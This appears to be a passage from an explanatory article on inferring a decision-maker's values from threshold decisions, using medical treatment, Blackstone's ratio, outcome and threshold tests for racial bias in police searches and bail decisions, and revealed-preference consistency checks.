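She should treat when (1 − q) × c is no greater than q × (1 − c). Multiplying out gives c − qc ≤ q − qc, which simplifies to c ≤ q. So she treats when the probability of a heart attack reaches c, which means her decision threshold equals the loss she assigns to a false alarm. If she starts treating at 10%, she assigns a loss of 0.1 to a false alarm and 0.9 to a miss, so she counts a miss as nine times as bad as needless treatment. In general, the ratio of the loss from a miss to the loss from a false alarm is (1 − c)/c.

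Making the two costs add up to 1 only fixes the scale. The formula also works when correct decisions have costs, as when a patient who is treated for a heart attack is still worse off than a healthy one. Laidlaw and Russell prove that any four costs reduce to a single c. Suppose the doctor assigns a cost of 0 to leaving a healthy patient alone, 3 to treating him, 23 to treating a patient with a heart attack and 50 to leaving that patient untreated. Needless treatment then adds 3 to the cost of the right decision and failing to treat a heart attack adds 27, so c = 3/(3 + 27) = 0.1.

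Medicine has the same rule in another form. If B is the benefit of treating a sick patient and H is the harm of treating a healthy one, the threshold is 1/(1 + B/H), which is again 10% when B is nine times H. Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, extended the rule to doctors who can also order a test. Such a doctor sends patients away below one threshold, tests them above it, and treats without testing above a second, higher threshold. The higher threshold also depends on how reliable and how risky the test is, so an observer who took it for c would underestimate how much she minds failing to treat a sick patient.

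The threshold also depends on the kind of decision. According to *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine*, clinicians may treat for malaria even when it is not very probable, because it can kill quickly, but want to be nearly certain before they start chemotherapy. A doctor with consistent values can have both thresholds, because the errors have different consequences.

### What one decision shows

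An observer who sees a single decision learns only which side of the threshold the probability is on. If the doctor treats a patient whose probability is 30%, c is at most 0.3, so she counts a miss as at least 0.7/0.3 ≈ 2.3 times as bad as a false alarm. This decision sets no upper limit on the ratio. If she then sends home a patient at 5%, c is above 0.05 and the ratio is below 19. Another decision narrows the range for c only if the patient's probability is between 5% and 30%. The observer learns nothing new when she treats someone at 60%, because a doctor who treats at 30% would also treat at 60%.

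The blog The Big Questions (2010) applies this reasoning to a juror. In its example, drawing from a certain urn is a crime, and the evidence makes it 98% likely that the defendant did it. A juror who won't convict has a threshold above 98%, so she would rather free 49 guilty people than convict one innocent person. The blogger thinks this is unreasonable and hopes that he himself would be convicted on such evidence. The juror's refusal sets no upper limit on her threshold, so she may be unwilling to convict without certainty.

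### Blackstone's ratio

In criminal trials, convicting an innocent person is the false alarm and acquitting a guilty one is the miss. The English jurist William Blackstone wrote in the eighteenth century that it is "better that ten guilty persons escape, than that one innocent suffer". If a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, then c/(1 − c) = 10 and

c = 10/11 ≈ 91%.

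Benjamin Franklin later wrote that it is better for a hundred guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer, which implies a threshold of 99%. Someone who considered the two errors equally bad would convict at 50%. Blackstone's sentence, read literally, gives only a bound, like the juror's refusal. He considers ten escapes better than one wrongful conviction but doesn't say that eleven would be worse, so his threshold is at least 91%.

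Pi, Parisi and Luppi (2020) point out that courts avoid defining "reasonable doubt" but readily endorse numerical ratios of this kind. In *Quantifying Reasonable Doubt* they propose defining it as the standard of proof that minimises the expected social cost of the two errors, using the judges' ratios as estimates of those costs. They argue that without a definition, two juries may reach different verdicts on the same facts because they understand the phrase differently. A verdict is therefore evidence of the threshold those jurors used, which may not be the one the judges had in mind.

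Lawyers sometimes try to find out jurors' thresholds in advance. *Error Aversions and Due Process* describes a Texas case in which the judge let counsel ask prospective jurors whether they agreed with Blackstone's ratio. To be consistent, a juror who agrees should refuse to convict when only 85% sure of guilt, although few jurors are likely to have worked this out.

The threshold is the probability of guilt at which the jury is indifferent between convicting and acquitting, whereas the number of errors depends on all the cases that come to court. A jury with Blackstone's threshold of 91% therefore need not acquit ten guilty defendants for every innocent one it convicts. Suppose that 80 of 100 defendants are each 95% likely to be guilty and the other 20 are each 50% likely. The jury convicts the 80, of whom about four are innocent, and acquits the 20, of whom about ten are guilty. That is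 about two and a half wrongful acquittals for each wrongful conviction.

### Do doctors use thresholds?

The method assumes that the agent acts when the probability reaches some threshold. *How do physicians decide to treat* (Djulbegovic, Elqayam and colleagues, 2014) tested this with 41 participants, nearly all practising physicians. They read descriptions of patients who might have a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. The probability of an embolism was always 50%, but the benefit of treatment relative to its harm varied. In the basic case, 98% of participants chose to treat. When the researchers lowered the ratio of benefit to harm, which should raise the threshold, 39% did. When they raised the ratio, everyone did. Both changes were in the direction the threshold rule predicts.

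The physicians' decisions matched the exact thresholds less well. On the published figures for benefit and harm, a 50% probability was high enough to justify treatment in all three cases, yet 25 of the 41 physicians withheld it when the ratio of benefit to harm was low. In the basic case, the researchers had also told them at what probability they should treat. Djulbegovic and colleagues conclude that physicians don't follow expected utility theory even when someone has done the calculation for them.

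An observer using inverse decision theory would conclude instead that these 25 considered needless treatment worse than a missed embolism. Some of the study's data support this conclusion. The participants rated how much they would regret each error, and in the low-ratio case the median participant expected to regret a missed treatment 0.98 times as much as a needless one, which implies a threshold of about 50.5%. Thresholds based on each person's own ratings matched 31 of the 41 decisions, while thresholds based on the published figures matched 16. Many of the physicians may therefore have been following the threshold rule with their own weights. But a model that combined the regret ratings with the published figures fitted better across all the cases, and people who have just decided to withhold treatment may adjust their ratings to match that decision.

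### Why obvious cases reveal nothing

Laidlaw and Russell's main result is that uncertainty makes an agent's preferences easier to identify. This is surprising, because an observer has more to work out when the results of the agent's choices are uncertain. They compare two travellers who may have a dangerous disease. A perfectly accurate test shows that the first is healthy, so nobody would quarantine him, however they weighed the risk of an epidemic against freedom of movement. The second has some symptoms and no test result, so people with different priorities will decide differently.

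This is because, under the threshold rule, when q is always 0 or 1, the doctor treats every patient at 1 and no patient at 0, whatever her c. A doctor who counts a miss as a thousand times as bad as a false alarm makes the same decisions as one who counts it as a thousandth as bad. Laidlaw and Russell prove that any method of estimating c to within a given error of less than 0.25 fails at least half the time for some true value of c, however many decisions are observed.

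Nearly obvious cases are only slightly more informative. Suppose all the doctor's patients have a probability of either 1% or 97%, and she treats only those at 97%. Then her threshold c lies between 1% and 97%, and she may count a miss as anything from 0.03 to 99 times as bad as a false alarm.

### How many decisions the observer needs

When the cases are uncertain enough, Laidlaw and Russell show that the observer can estimate c from

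m ≥ log(2/δ) / (p_c × ε)

decisions. The symbols mean the following:

- m is the number of decisions he observes.
- ε is the largest error in c that he will accept.
- δ is the chance he will accept of missing that target.
- p_c measures how common cases near the threshold are. At least a share p_c × ε of all cases must lie within ε above the threshold, and at least the same share within ε below it.

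The logarithm is natural. To place c within ε, the observer needs to see at least one case in a narrow band just above the threshold, which the doctor treats, and one in a narrow band just below, which she doesn't. Each new case has a chance of at least p_c × ε of falling in the upper band, so the chance that all m cases miss it is at most (1 − p_c × ε)^m, which is less than e^(−m × p_c × ε). If m is as large as the formula requires, this chance is at most δ/2. The same holds for the lower band, so the chance of missing at least one band is at most δ.

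Suppose the doctor's threshold is 10% and the observer wants to know it to within two percentage points, with 95% confidence. If her patients' probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, p_c is 1 and he needs log(40)/0.02, or 185 decisions. If most patients are clearly sick or clearly well, and only 0.2% fall in each two-point band on either side of the threshold, p_c is 0.1 and he needs 1,845. In both cases he can conclude that c is between 8% and 12%, which means she counts a miss as 7.3 to 11.5 times as bad as a false alarm.

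For a given p_c, halving the error requires only twice as many decisions. (An opinion poll needs four times as many respondents to halve its error.) Laidlaw and Russell also prove that, in general, no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

Observing more decisions does not narrow the range for c if the new cases have the same probabilities as the old ones. Swartz and colleagues considered doctors who rely on a few tests with yes-or-no results. Two such tests sort patients into only four groups, with probabilities of, say, 2%, 7%, 25% and 70%. If a doctor treats the top two groups, we can infer only that c is between 0.07 and 0.25 and the ratio is between 3 and 13, however many patients from these groups we observe.

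### Agents who use only some of the evidence

So far the doctor has used all the information that the observer has. In a busy emergency room she may look only at blood pressure and heart rate and ignore the electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity. Suppose her patients fall into four groups:

| Blood pressure and heart rate | ECG | Share of row's patients with this pressure and rate | Probability given all the evidence | Probability without the ECG | Decision |
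|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worrying | Abnormal | 25% | 36% | 12% | Treat |
| Worrying | Normal | 75% | 4% | 12% | Treat |
| Less worrying | Abnormal | 20% | 32% | 8% | Don't treat |
| Less worrying | Normal | 80% | 2% | 8% | Don't treat |

If the observer calculates each patient's probability of disease from all the evidence, he sees the doctor treat patients at 4% and send others home at 32%, and no single threshold fits her choices. If he knows that she ignores the ECG, he can calculate the probabilities without it. By those probabilities, she treats patients at 12% but not at 8%, so her threshold lies in between. She is making serious mistakes, but he can still work out how she weighs a missed case against a false alarm.

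Laidlaw and Russell show that this works in general, with the same formula for the number of decisions, if p_c now describes the probabilities given the evidence she uses. The observer must know which evidence she uses, and she must make the best decisions that evidence allows. A technical condition also requires that, if she minded false alarms more, she would switch some decisions from treating to not treating, and none the other way. Agents who simply ignore part of the evidence meet this condition.

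If the observer doesn't know which items of evidence she uses, he has to infer that as well, and the number of decisions he needs to observe can grow with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε. It also grows in proportion to the number of items she uses, but only with the logarithm of the number she could have used. It may therefore still be feasible to study a doctor who relies on three items out of a thousand.

But the observer also needs to tell the agent's rule apart from the alternatives. Laidlaw and Russell construct a case with two measurements that are always both positive or both negative. An agent who looks only at the first and acts when it is positive behaves optimally for a threshold of 40%. One who does the same with the second behaves optimally for a threshold of 60%. The two agents always make the same decisions, yet the first considers a miss one and a half times as bad as a false alarm, and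 the second considers it only two thirds as bad. A case in which the measurements disagreed would let the observer tell the agents apart, but none ever arises. To rule out such examples, Laidlaw and Russell assume that a different set of evidence would lead either to the same probabilities or to noticeably different decisions.

Laidlaw and Russell prove that an observer who knows only that an agent's average cost is close to the minimum may be unable to identify c, however many decisions he sees. From the two expected costs above, the extra cost of a wrong decision is exactly the distance between q and c. If the doctor's threshold is 10% and she carelessly treats a patient at 8%, she loses only 0.02, on a scale where the two errors together cost 1. An agent can therefore be careless near her threshold and lose very little, but the observer relies on those decisions to identify c.

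### Which cases to observe

An observer can learn more about an agent's values from cases in which the agent might reasonably go either way than from clear-cut ones. For example, a hospital's records of patients with an unclear diagnosis reveal more about its doctors' priorities than its records of textbook heart attacks.

If he can choose the cases, he needs far fewer. He can start with a patient at 50%, move to 25% if the doctor treats and to 75% if she doesn't, and keep halving the range, much as the observer did with the umbrella. Five answers narrow c to a range about three percentage points wide, whereas observing cases as they arrived took 185 decisions to narrow it to four points. But the cases are hypothetical, and Laidlaw and Russell note that people may find it hard to judge such comparisons in the abstract and may choose differently when they learn the risks from experience.

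Cases near the threshold are also probably the hardest to decide. Some researchers who study people's preferences choose questions that people find easy to answer, and report that they learn more that way. Laidlaw and Russell see no contradiction between this and the need for cases near the threshold. Easy questions produce more reliable answers, but only answers close to the threshold can locate it exactly, so the observer has to trade reliability against precision.

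He can also compare thresholds between groups. If the doctor treats insured patients at 10% and uninsured ones only at 20%, she counts a miss as nine times as bad as a false alarm for the first group and four times as bad for the second. Laidlaw and Russell suggest using such comparisons to test for unfair treatment. But a difference doesn't prove that she cares less about uninsured patients, since needless treatment may harm them more if they have to pay for it.

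### When the observer has the wrong probabilities

All of these results assume that the observer and the agent assign the same probability to each case. If their odds differ by some factor, the inferred trade-off will be wrong by the same factor. The ratio (1 − c)/c is the odds against a heart attack at the point where the doctor starts treating. Suppose she starts when she thinks the odds are 9 to 1 against, but the observer puts the odds for the same patients at 18 to 1 against, a probability of 5.3%. He will conclude that she counts a miss as 18 times as bad as a false alarm, when she counts it as nine times as bad.

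Laidlaw and Russell acknowledge that the observer rarely knows the true probabilities, and suggest estimating them from data with standard statistical methods. This works only if the doctor's own estimates are accurate. If 18 to 1 is correct and she overestimates the risk, better data will make the observer more confident in the wrong ratio.

If she notices things that his records omit, such as how pale a patient looks, she will seem to treat some patients at 6% risk and send others home at 14%, and he will see that something is missing. But if she overestimates every patient's risk to the same degree, her decisions won't alert him to the problem. She will treat patients above what he takes to be a 5.3% risk and send home those below it, just as an accurate doctor who was more afraid of missing a heart attack would.

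## Using failure rates across many decisions as evidence of values

To infer a trade-off from a decision threshold, the observer needs the probability in each case. Often he doesn't know it, but he may know how the decisions turned out. A single bad outcome is weak evidence about the decision-maker's values, but over thousands of decisions the failure rate shows how much risk she was accepting. If an officer finds drugs on 13% of the drivers she searches, their average probability of carrying drugs was about 13%, whatever she believed at the time.

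The economist Gary Becker used this idea to test for discrimination in lending. He proposed comparing how often white and minority borrowers repay their loans. The simplest test, called benchmarking, compares how often a bank approves each group, but a difference there may mean only that fewer applicants in one group can repay. Suppose a bank cares only about profit and lends to anyone who is at least 90% likely to repay. Applicants who barely qualify will then repay 90% of the time in both groups, even if one group has far fewer qualified applicants. If, among borrowers who barely qualify, minority borrowers repay 95% of the time and white borrowers 90%, the bank must be turning away minority applicants who are 92% likely to repay while accepting white applicants who are 90% likely to. The bank loses profit by doing this, and Becker took its willingness to do so as the mark of bias.

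Economists call this the outcome test. For police searches, a higher failure rate for a group, rather than a lower one, suggests bias against it. If searches of minority drivers turn up contraband less often than searches of white drivers, officers seem to be searching minority drivers on weaker suspicion.

### Why average failure rates mislead

Becker's argument is about marginal cases, the ones that barely meet the standard. Records usually show only the average result for all the cases that met it, which can differ widely from the result for marginal cases. Suppose officers search every driver whose risk of carrying contraband is above 20%. Of the drivers they search in group A, half have a 25% risk and half have a 75% risk, while those in group B all have a 25% risk. Searches succeed 50% of the time in group A and 25% of the time in group B. An observer who compares these hit rates will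 conclude that officers are harder on group B, although they apply the same standard to everyone and the least suspicious drivers they search have a 25% risk in both groups.

This is the problem of infra-marginality, and it can also hide a real double standard. Suppose half the drivers in group B instead have a 10% risk and half have a 90% risk, and officers search anyone in that group whose risk is above 5%. The hit rate is now 50% in both groups, even though officers search drivers in group B whom they would not have searched in group A.

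Combining the two tests doesn't solve the problem. In *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016) construct an example in which officers search 71% of red drivers and 64% of blue drivers, and find contraband on 39% and 44% of those they search. Both tests point to discrimination against red drivers. These figures could result from search thresholds of 30% for red drivers and 35% for blue drivers, but also from thresholds of 30% and 25%, if guilty and innocent blue drivers are easier to tell apart.

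In 2001, the economists John Knowles, Nicola Persico and Petra Todd argued that drivers' reactions remove the problem. If one kind of driver were more likely to carry contraband, officers would search that kind more, and those drivers would carry less until every kind was equally likely to carry it. The average search would then be as likely to find contraband as the marginal one. But critics pointed out that this requires drivers to know how likely officers are to search them.

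### Estimating thresholds from many police departments

Simoiu and colleagues instead estimate the thresholds directly with their threshold test. In their model, an officer who stops a driver estimates the probability p that the driver is carrying contraband. The officer searches if p is at least t, the threshold the department applies to drivers of that race, and a search finds contraband with probability p. Within each department, the values of p for drivers of a given race follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1 determined by its average and spread.

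Each combination of race and department therefore has three unknowns, the average, the spread and the threshold, but the records supply only a search rate and a hit rate. Simoiu and colleagues assume that the average and the spread are each the sum, on a logarithmic scale, of one term for the driver's race and one for the department. With four races and 100 departments, this leaves 606 unknowns for 800 observed rates. They also assume that thresholds for the same race are similar across departments, which helps where officers made few stops.

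They applied the test to 4.5 million stops by the 100 largest local police departments in North Carolina between 2009 and 2014.

| Driver's race | Stops | Search rate | Hit rate | Estimated threshold (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 2,227,214 | 3.1% | 32% | 15% (14–16%) |
| Black | 1,810,608 | 5.4% | 29% | 7% (3–10%) |
| Hispanic | 384,186 | 4.1% | 19% | 6% (5–8%) |
| Asian | 67,508 | 1.7% | 26% | 13% (11–16%) |

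Hit rates for white and Black drivers differ by only three percentage points, but the estimated search threshold for Black drivers is less than half that for white drivers. By the threshold formula, an officer who starts searching at a 15% chance of finding contraband counts missed contraband as 5.7 times as bad as a fruitless search, and one who starts at 7% counts it as 13 times as bad. If finding contraband matters equally to officers regardless of the driver's race, they mind a fruitless search of a Black driver less than half as much as one of a white driver. This conclusion also assumes that officers estimated the risks accurately.

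In Raleigh, the outcome test and the threshold test give opposite results. Officers there searched 4% of the Black drivers they stopped and 2% of the white drivers, and found contraband in 16% and 13% of those searches. By the outcome test, the lower success rate for white drivers indicates discrimination against them. The threshold test indicates discrimination against Black drivers, because it estimates that officers searched them when the chance of finding contraband was at least 6%, compared with 9% for white drivers. Simoiu and colleagues attribute the difference to a small group of Black drivers who were very likely to be carrying contraband, and whose searches raised the average success rate. The records offer some independent support for this, since stopped Black drivers were three times as likely as white drivers to be searched because the officer had seen suspected contraband.

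The results held up in several checks. The gap between the races remained when Simoiu and colleagues simulated officers whose thresholds varied randomly from stop to stop, and when they analysed each year, time of day, age group and gender separately. When they counted only searches based on probable cause, leaving out those probably prompted by a driver's probation status, the thresholds rose to 40% for white drivers, 38% for Asian, 21% for Hispanic and 8% for Black drivers. As a placebo test, they replaced race with the day of the week and found almost no differences.

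The model also reproduces the observed search and hit rates closely, but this is weaker support than it seems, because the example of the red and blue drivers shows that different thresholds can produce identical rates. The estimated thresholds are reliable only if the assumptions about how risk is distributed are. Officers may also have had reasons for a lower threshold that the records omit. If they more often suspected Black drivers of carrying cocaine and white drivers of carrying marijuana, they could have applied a lower threshold to Black drivers because they thought carrying cocaine was more serious. Another possible reason is that searches take less time in heavily policed neighbourhoods. The method has spread despite these limits, and *A large-scale analysis of racial disparities in police stops* (2017) applied it separately to each American state with suitable data.

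### Randomly assigned judges

Another way to study marginal cases is to compare decision-makers who differ in strictness but receive similar cases. American bail judges decide whether defendants wait for trial at home or in jail, and many courts assign judges to cases more or less at random. Suppose strict judges release 60 of every 100 white defendants, and police rearrest 6 of them before trial, while lenient judges release 70, and police rearrest 9. The lenient judges' ten extra releases account for three extra rearrests, so white defendants at the margin have a 30% risk of rearrest. Suppose also that strict judges release 50 of every 100 Black defendants, with 7 rearrests, and lenient judges release 60, with 9. The ten extra releases then account for two extra rearrests, so the marginal risk for Black defendants is 20%.

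At the margin, judges release white defendants with a 30% risk of rearrest and detain Black defendants whose risk is barely above 20%. An observer who looked only at averages might think that judges were too lenient with Black defendants, because police rearrested a larger share of the Black defendants on release than of the white defendants on release.

In their 2017 working paper *Racial Bias in Bail Decisions*, Arnold, Dobbie and Yang used this method in Miami and Philadelphia. They estimated that release raised the chance of rearrest by 24.6 percentage points for marginal white defendants and by 4.9 points for marginal Black defendants, a gap of 19.8 points when calculated before rounding. A simple comparison of average outcomes suggested, if anything, bias against white defendants.

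The method assumes that a lenient judge releases everyone a strict judge would release, plus some others. If the two judges rank defendants differently, the ten extra releases in the example are only the net difference between the groups they release, and the rearrest rate calculated from that difference isn't the rate at either judge's margin. Arnold, Dobbie and Yang also need enough judges for leniency to vary almost continuously. They calculate that the limited number of judges could bias their estimate by at most 1.1 points, which is far too little to explain the gap. Their estimate averages over many judges' margins, and it must give each judge the same weight for both races.

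*Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2022) tests whether New York City judges release white and Black defendants at the same rate when the defendants would behave the same way if released. Nobody can observe how a jailed defendant would have behaved, but the paper shows that knowing the average risk in each group is enough to make the comparison. Suppose a judge releases 70 of 100 Black defendants, and 20 of those 70 reoffend or miss court. If 40 of the 100 would have done so had she released everyone, she released 20 of those 40 (50%) and 50 of the other 60 (83%). Suppose she also releases 76 of 100 white defendants, 18 of those 76 reoffend or miss court, and 30 of the 100 would have done so had she released everyone. She then released 18 of those 30 (60%) and 58 of the other 70 (83%). Her overall release rates differ by six percentage points, and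 about half of that gap remains between Black and white defendants who would behave alike.

To estimate the average risks, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull looked at how misconduct rises with the share of defendants a judge releases, and extended the trend to an imaginary judge who releases everyone. In New York, the release rates of white and Black defendants differed by 6.8 percentage points. By their most conservative estimate, 4.2 of those points, or 62%, remained when comparing defendants with the same potential for misconduct, and 87% of judges contributed to such disparities. These estimates assume that cases are randomly assigned, that the extrapolation is accurate and that misconduct is the right measure of what judges are legally supposed to prevent, but they don't assume any theory of how judges decide.

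For the same reason, the 4.2 points do not measure the judges' values. A judge with a single threshold may treat race as evidence of risk because average risk differs between the groups, which economists call statistical discrimination. She will then release Black defendants less often than white defendants who would behave just as well, even if she values their freedom equally. To separate the causes, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull added a model of how judges differ in their preferences and their skill at predicting misconduct. They found evidence of both statistical discrimination and racial bias, which could mean either preferences or stereotypes.

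### When the judge weighs other things

Even an observer who knew the exact risk of each judge's marginal defendants might not learn whether she was biased. Canay, Mogstad and Mountjoy (2022), in *On the Use of Outcome Tests for Detecting Bias in Decision Making*, describe a judge who releases a defendant when

actual risk of misconduct ≤ c + λ + β.

Here c is the harm she expects detention to do, such as the loss of a job, measured on the same scale as the risk. The term λ is the actual risk minus the risk she predicts, so it is negative when she overestimates the danger. The term β is her taste for releasing this kind of defendant, and racial prejudice would lower it for one race. All three may depend on the defendant's race and other characteristics.

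Suppose a judge has no prejudice and predicts accurately, but worries about children. She releases parents up to a risk of 40% and everyone else up to 20%, whatever their race. Half the defendants of each race are parents. Among white defendants, however, 30 parents and 10 others happen to be close to their cutoffs, while among Black defendants 10 parents and 30 others are. The average marginal risk is then

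white: (30 × 40% + 10 × 20%) / 40 = 35%

Black: (10 × 40% + 30 × 20%) / 40 = 25%.

The outcome test would show a ten-point bias against Black defendants even though the judge has none. Canay and colleagues prove that the test can fail in this way even when the characteristic it neglects, such as parenthood, is equally common in both groups.

The test can also miss real bias. Suppose a second judge uses the same cutoffs for white defendants but lowers both by ten percentage points for Black defendants, to 30% for parents and 10% for others. The defendants at the margin are 10 parents and 30 others among white defendants, and 30 parents and 10 others among Black defendants. The average marginal risk is 25% in both groups, so she passes the test, although she is stricter with every Black defendant than with a white one in the same situation.

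Canay and colleagues show that the test works if each judge has a single cutoff for each race, and that cutoff doesn't depend on anything else the judge can see but the researcher can't. They consider this a substantial restriction on how judges behave, and they criticise Arnold, Dobbie and Yang for testing for bias without imposing it. Even if random assignment reveals the marginal outcomes, a gap between them may not reflect bias.

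Hull (2021), in *What Marginal Outcome Tests Can Tell Us About Racially Biased Decision-Making*, replied to an earlier version of this argument by defining bias differently. He asks whether the judge could have used any information, including race, to predict misconduct accurately and then apply one threshold to everybody. If so, the defendants she is undecided about, called marginal defendants, all have a predicted risk equal to her threshold, say 25%. Because her predictions are accurate, 25% of the marginal defendants in each group will misbehave. So if misconduct rates among marginal defendants differ between groups, she cannot have been applying one threshold to accurate predictions. This conclusion requires only that she ranks defendants in some order and is undecided about some in each group.

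Hull also objects that under Canay and colleagues' approach, whether a judge counts as biased depends on which information the observer includes. Suppose two defendants look the same to a judge. She correctly thinks that people like them have a 20% risk, and she releases both because her threshold is 25%. A complete record of their interviews would show that one has a 10% risk and the other a 30% risk. Measured against that record, she seems to have a cutoff of 15% for the first and 35% for the second, because λ includes the effect of her missing information. Canay and colleagues' condition then fails, and they would call the test uninformative. On Hull's definition she passes, which seems right for a judge who overlooked something but applied the same standard to everyone.

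Given this reply, the test can still be used to reject one specific account of the judge's behaviour, but it isn't a test for prejudice. On Hull's definition, the judge who worries about children exhibits racial bias because she departs from her legal mandate in a way that produces different marginal rates. A court administrator may want to know that, but someone trying to infer the judge's values would be badly wrong to conclude from it that she cares less about Black defendants.

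### Dislike or false beliefs

In Canay and colleagues' formula, dislike and error have the same effect. Suppose one judge predicts risk accurately but releases white defendants up to a risk of 30% and Black defendants only up to 20%. A second judge uses a threshold of 30% for everyone but overestimates every Black defendant's risk by ten points. The first judge has a β of −10 points for Black defendants, and the second has a λ of −10 points. Both release the same people, so comparing outcomes cannot distinguish them.

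A false belief about a group's average is enough to produce such an error. If a judge gives equal weight to the group average and to what she learns about the individual, then overestimating the average by 20 points will make each member seem 10 points riskier. Similarly, an observer would find the North Carolina thresholds of 15% and 7% if officers searched everyone at a perceived risk of 15% but overestimated the odds for Black drivers by a factor of 2.3.

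Arnold, Dobbie and Yang concluded from indirect evidence that the judges they studied were probably relying on stereotypes. Full-time judges and experienced part-time judges showed less bias than inexperienced ones, as one would expect if practice corrects false beliefs. Black defendants were over-represented among the highest-risk defendants, which could lead people to exaggerate the risk of the whole group. Hispanic defendants were not over-represented in this way, and the judges showed no bias against them. White and Black judges showed similar bias, but those estimates were too imprecise to be strong evidence. These findings don't rule out dislike, because less prejudiced judges might, for example, stay in the job longer. In a 2020 appendix of corrections to the published article, the three economists state explicitly that their definition of bias covers both a judge who applies a stricter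 threshold to Black defendants and one who overestimates the risk of releasing them.

Hull shows that an observer can learn more if he knows how outcomes change as a judge becomes more lenient. A judge who ranks defendants accurately releases the safest first, so each additional defendant she releases should be riskier than the last. If the risk of marginal defendants rises within each race, accurate predictions can explain her decisions, with one threshold for both races if their marginal rates are equal and two if they aren't. If that risk stays level or falls, she is either predicting badly or pursuing some other aim. But a rising pattern doesn't prove that she predicts well. The judge who adds ten points to every Black defendant's risk still ranks Black defendants correctly among themselves, so her decisions can't be distinguished from those of a judge who dislikes them.

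### Decisions that no threshold can explain

*Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (Rambachan, 2022) develops a test for prediction errors that allows judges to have almost any values. It looks for cases where a judge released higher-risk defendants and detained lower-risk ones. Suppose that among young white defendants, she releases some with long records of missing court, and 40% of them fail to appear. If she predicts accurately, her threshold for young white defendants must be at least 40%. She also detains 30 of every 100 young white defendants with clean records. If at most 20% of those 30 would have failed to appear, her threshold must be at most 20%. No threshold satisfies both conditions. Private information can't explain the conflict, because the two averages are incompatible however she chose whom to release and whom to detain.

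The 20% has to come from other judges' decisions, since nobody sees what jailed defendants would have done if released. Suppose lenient judges release 95 of every 100 young white defendants with clean records, and four fail to appear. Even if all five they detain would also have failed to appear, the total is nine in 100. If cases are assigned randomly, the same limit applies to the strict judge's defendants. She released 70 of every 100 and three failed to appear, so at most six of the 30 she detained, or 20%, would have failed to appear.

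The test has to assume that some characteristics affect the judge's predictions but not how much she minds each error. Here, how much she minds an error may depend on a person's race and age, but whether the person has missed court before may affect only her predictions. Rambachan proves that without such an assumption, any pattern of decisions is consistent with accurate predictions. For example, the judge might have a threshold of 40% for people with long records and 20% for people with clean ones.

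In *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*, Rambachan and Ludwig (2024) applied the test to the 25 New York judges with the most cases between November 2008 and November 2013, who together decided 243,118 cases. They used machine learning to sort defendants into ten levels of predicted risk and compared each judge's decisions across the levels. The table gives the share of judges whose decisions failed the test, before and after correcting for failures expected by chance when testing 25 judges.

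| What the judge may care about, apart from failure to appear | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 48% | 24% |
| Race | 48% | 24% |
| Race and age | 48% | 20% |
| Race and whether the charge is a felony | 56% | 32% |

So at least five of the 25 judges seem to have made systematic mistakes. The others may have made mistakes too, since the test detects only mistakes that no permitted set of values could explain. When Rambachan and Ludwig counted rearrests as well as missed court dates, at least 64% of judges failed the test. A judge may also fail because the assumption about her values is wrong. For instance, if she is reluctant to jail people with certain family circumstances, and those people miss court more often, her decisions could look like errors. The data predate New York's 2019 bail reform, which changed when judges can set bail.

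Every judge's largest violation involved defendants in the two lowest or two highest levels of predicted risk, while decisions about defendants in the middle were consistent with accurate predictions. Where the estimates were precise enough to show a direction, judges underreacted to risk, treating very safe and very risky defendants as more alike than they were. An observer who assumed that such a judge predicted accurately would misread her values. Suppose she applies a 25% risk threshold for detention to every defendant, but estimates a 25% risk both for a defendant whose true risk is 10% and for one whose true risk is 40%. The observer would infer that her threshold is 10% for safe defendants and 40% for risky ones, as if she cared more about the freedom of people who are likely to abscond.

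## Testing whether the choices fit any stable set of values

At least five of the 25 New York judges made decisions that no permitted set of values could explain. An observer who skipped that test could still have calculated a threshold for each of them, because estimation methods produce a number whether or not the agent has the values they assume. The observer should therefore check that some utility function fits an agent's choices before estimating one.

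Two questions that the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979 show how a single choice can mislead an observer. The first is a choice between 3,000 Israeli pounds for sure and an 80% chance of 4,000. The second is a choice between a 25% chance of 3,000 and a 20% chance of 4,000. Let winning nothing have a utility of 0 and winning 4,000 a utility of 1. Someone who takes the sure 3,000 values it at more than 0.8. If she also takes the 20% chance of 4,000, then 0.2 is greater than 0.25 × u(3,000), so she values 3,000 at less than 0.8. Either answer alone would give the observer a sensible estimate, but no utility for 3,000 fits both.

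*Axioms and Anomalies with Finite Data* (Lim and Strzalecki, 2026) reports that 20% of people chose the gamble over the sure prize in one question, and 65% chose the riskier gamble in the other. If the same people answered both questions, at least 45% of them gave the conflicting pair of answers.

### Cycles

The simplest test is to check for cycles. Suppose someone picks a job in Leeds over one in York, York over Hull, and Hull over Leeds. A utility function would have to satisfy u(Leeds) > u(York) > u(Hull) > u(Leeds), which is impossible. The test assumes that she prefers each job she picks to the one she rejects. If the observer allowed for indifference, he could explain any choices by supposing she finds every option equally good.

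Passing this test may mean very little. With three jobs, there are eight ways to answer the three questions and only two form a cycle, so someone who decides by tossing a coin passes 75% of the time. With five jobs and all ten comparisons, the same person would pass only 12% of the time. The power of a test is the probability that a random chooser fails it, which is 25% with three jobs and 88% with five.

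### Choices from a budget

An agent who divides a budget reveals more than one who chooses between two options, because she rejects every other combination she could have afforded. Suppose a woman has 10 tokens to spend on tickets for a coin toss. Each heads ticket pays £1 if the coin lands heads, and each tails ticket pays £1 if it lands tails. The ticket prices change from Monday to Tuesday.

| Day | Price of heads ticket | Price of tails ticket | What she buys | Cost of the other day's purchase |
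|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 1 token | 2 tokens | 2 heads, 4 tails | 8 tokens |
| Tuesday | 2 tokens | 1 token | 4 heads, 2 tails | 8 tokens |

On Monday she could have bought Tuesday's tickets for 8 tokens and spent the other 2 on more tickets. If she prefers more money to less, she must prefer Monday's purchase to Tuesday's. But on Tuesday she could have bought Monday's tickets with 2 tokens to spare, so she must also prefer Tuesday's purchase to Monday's. No utility function fits both choices, however likely she thinks heads is.

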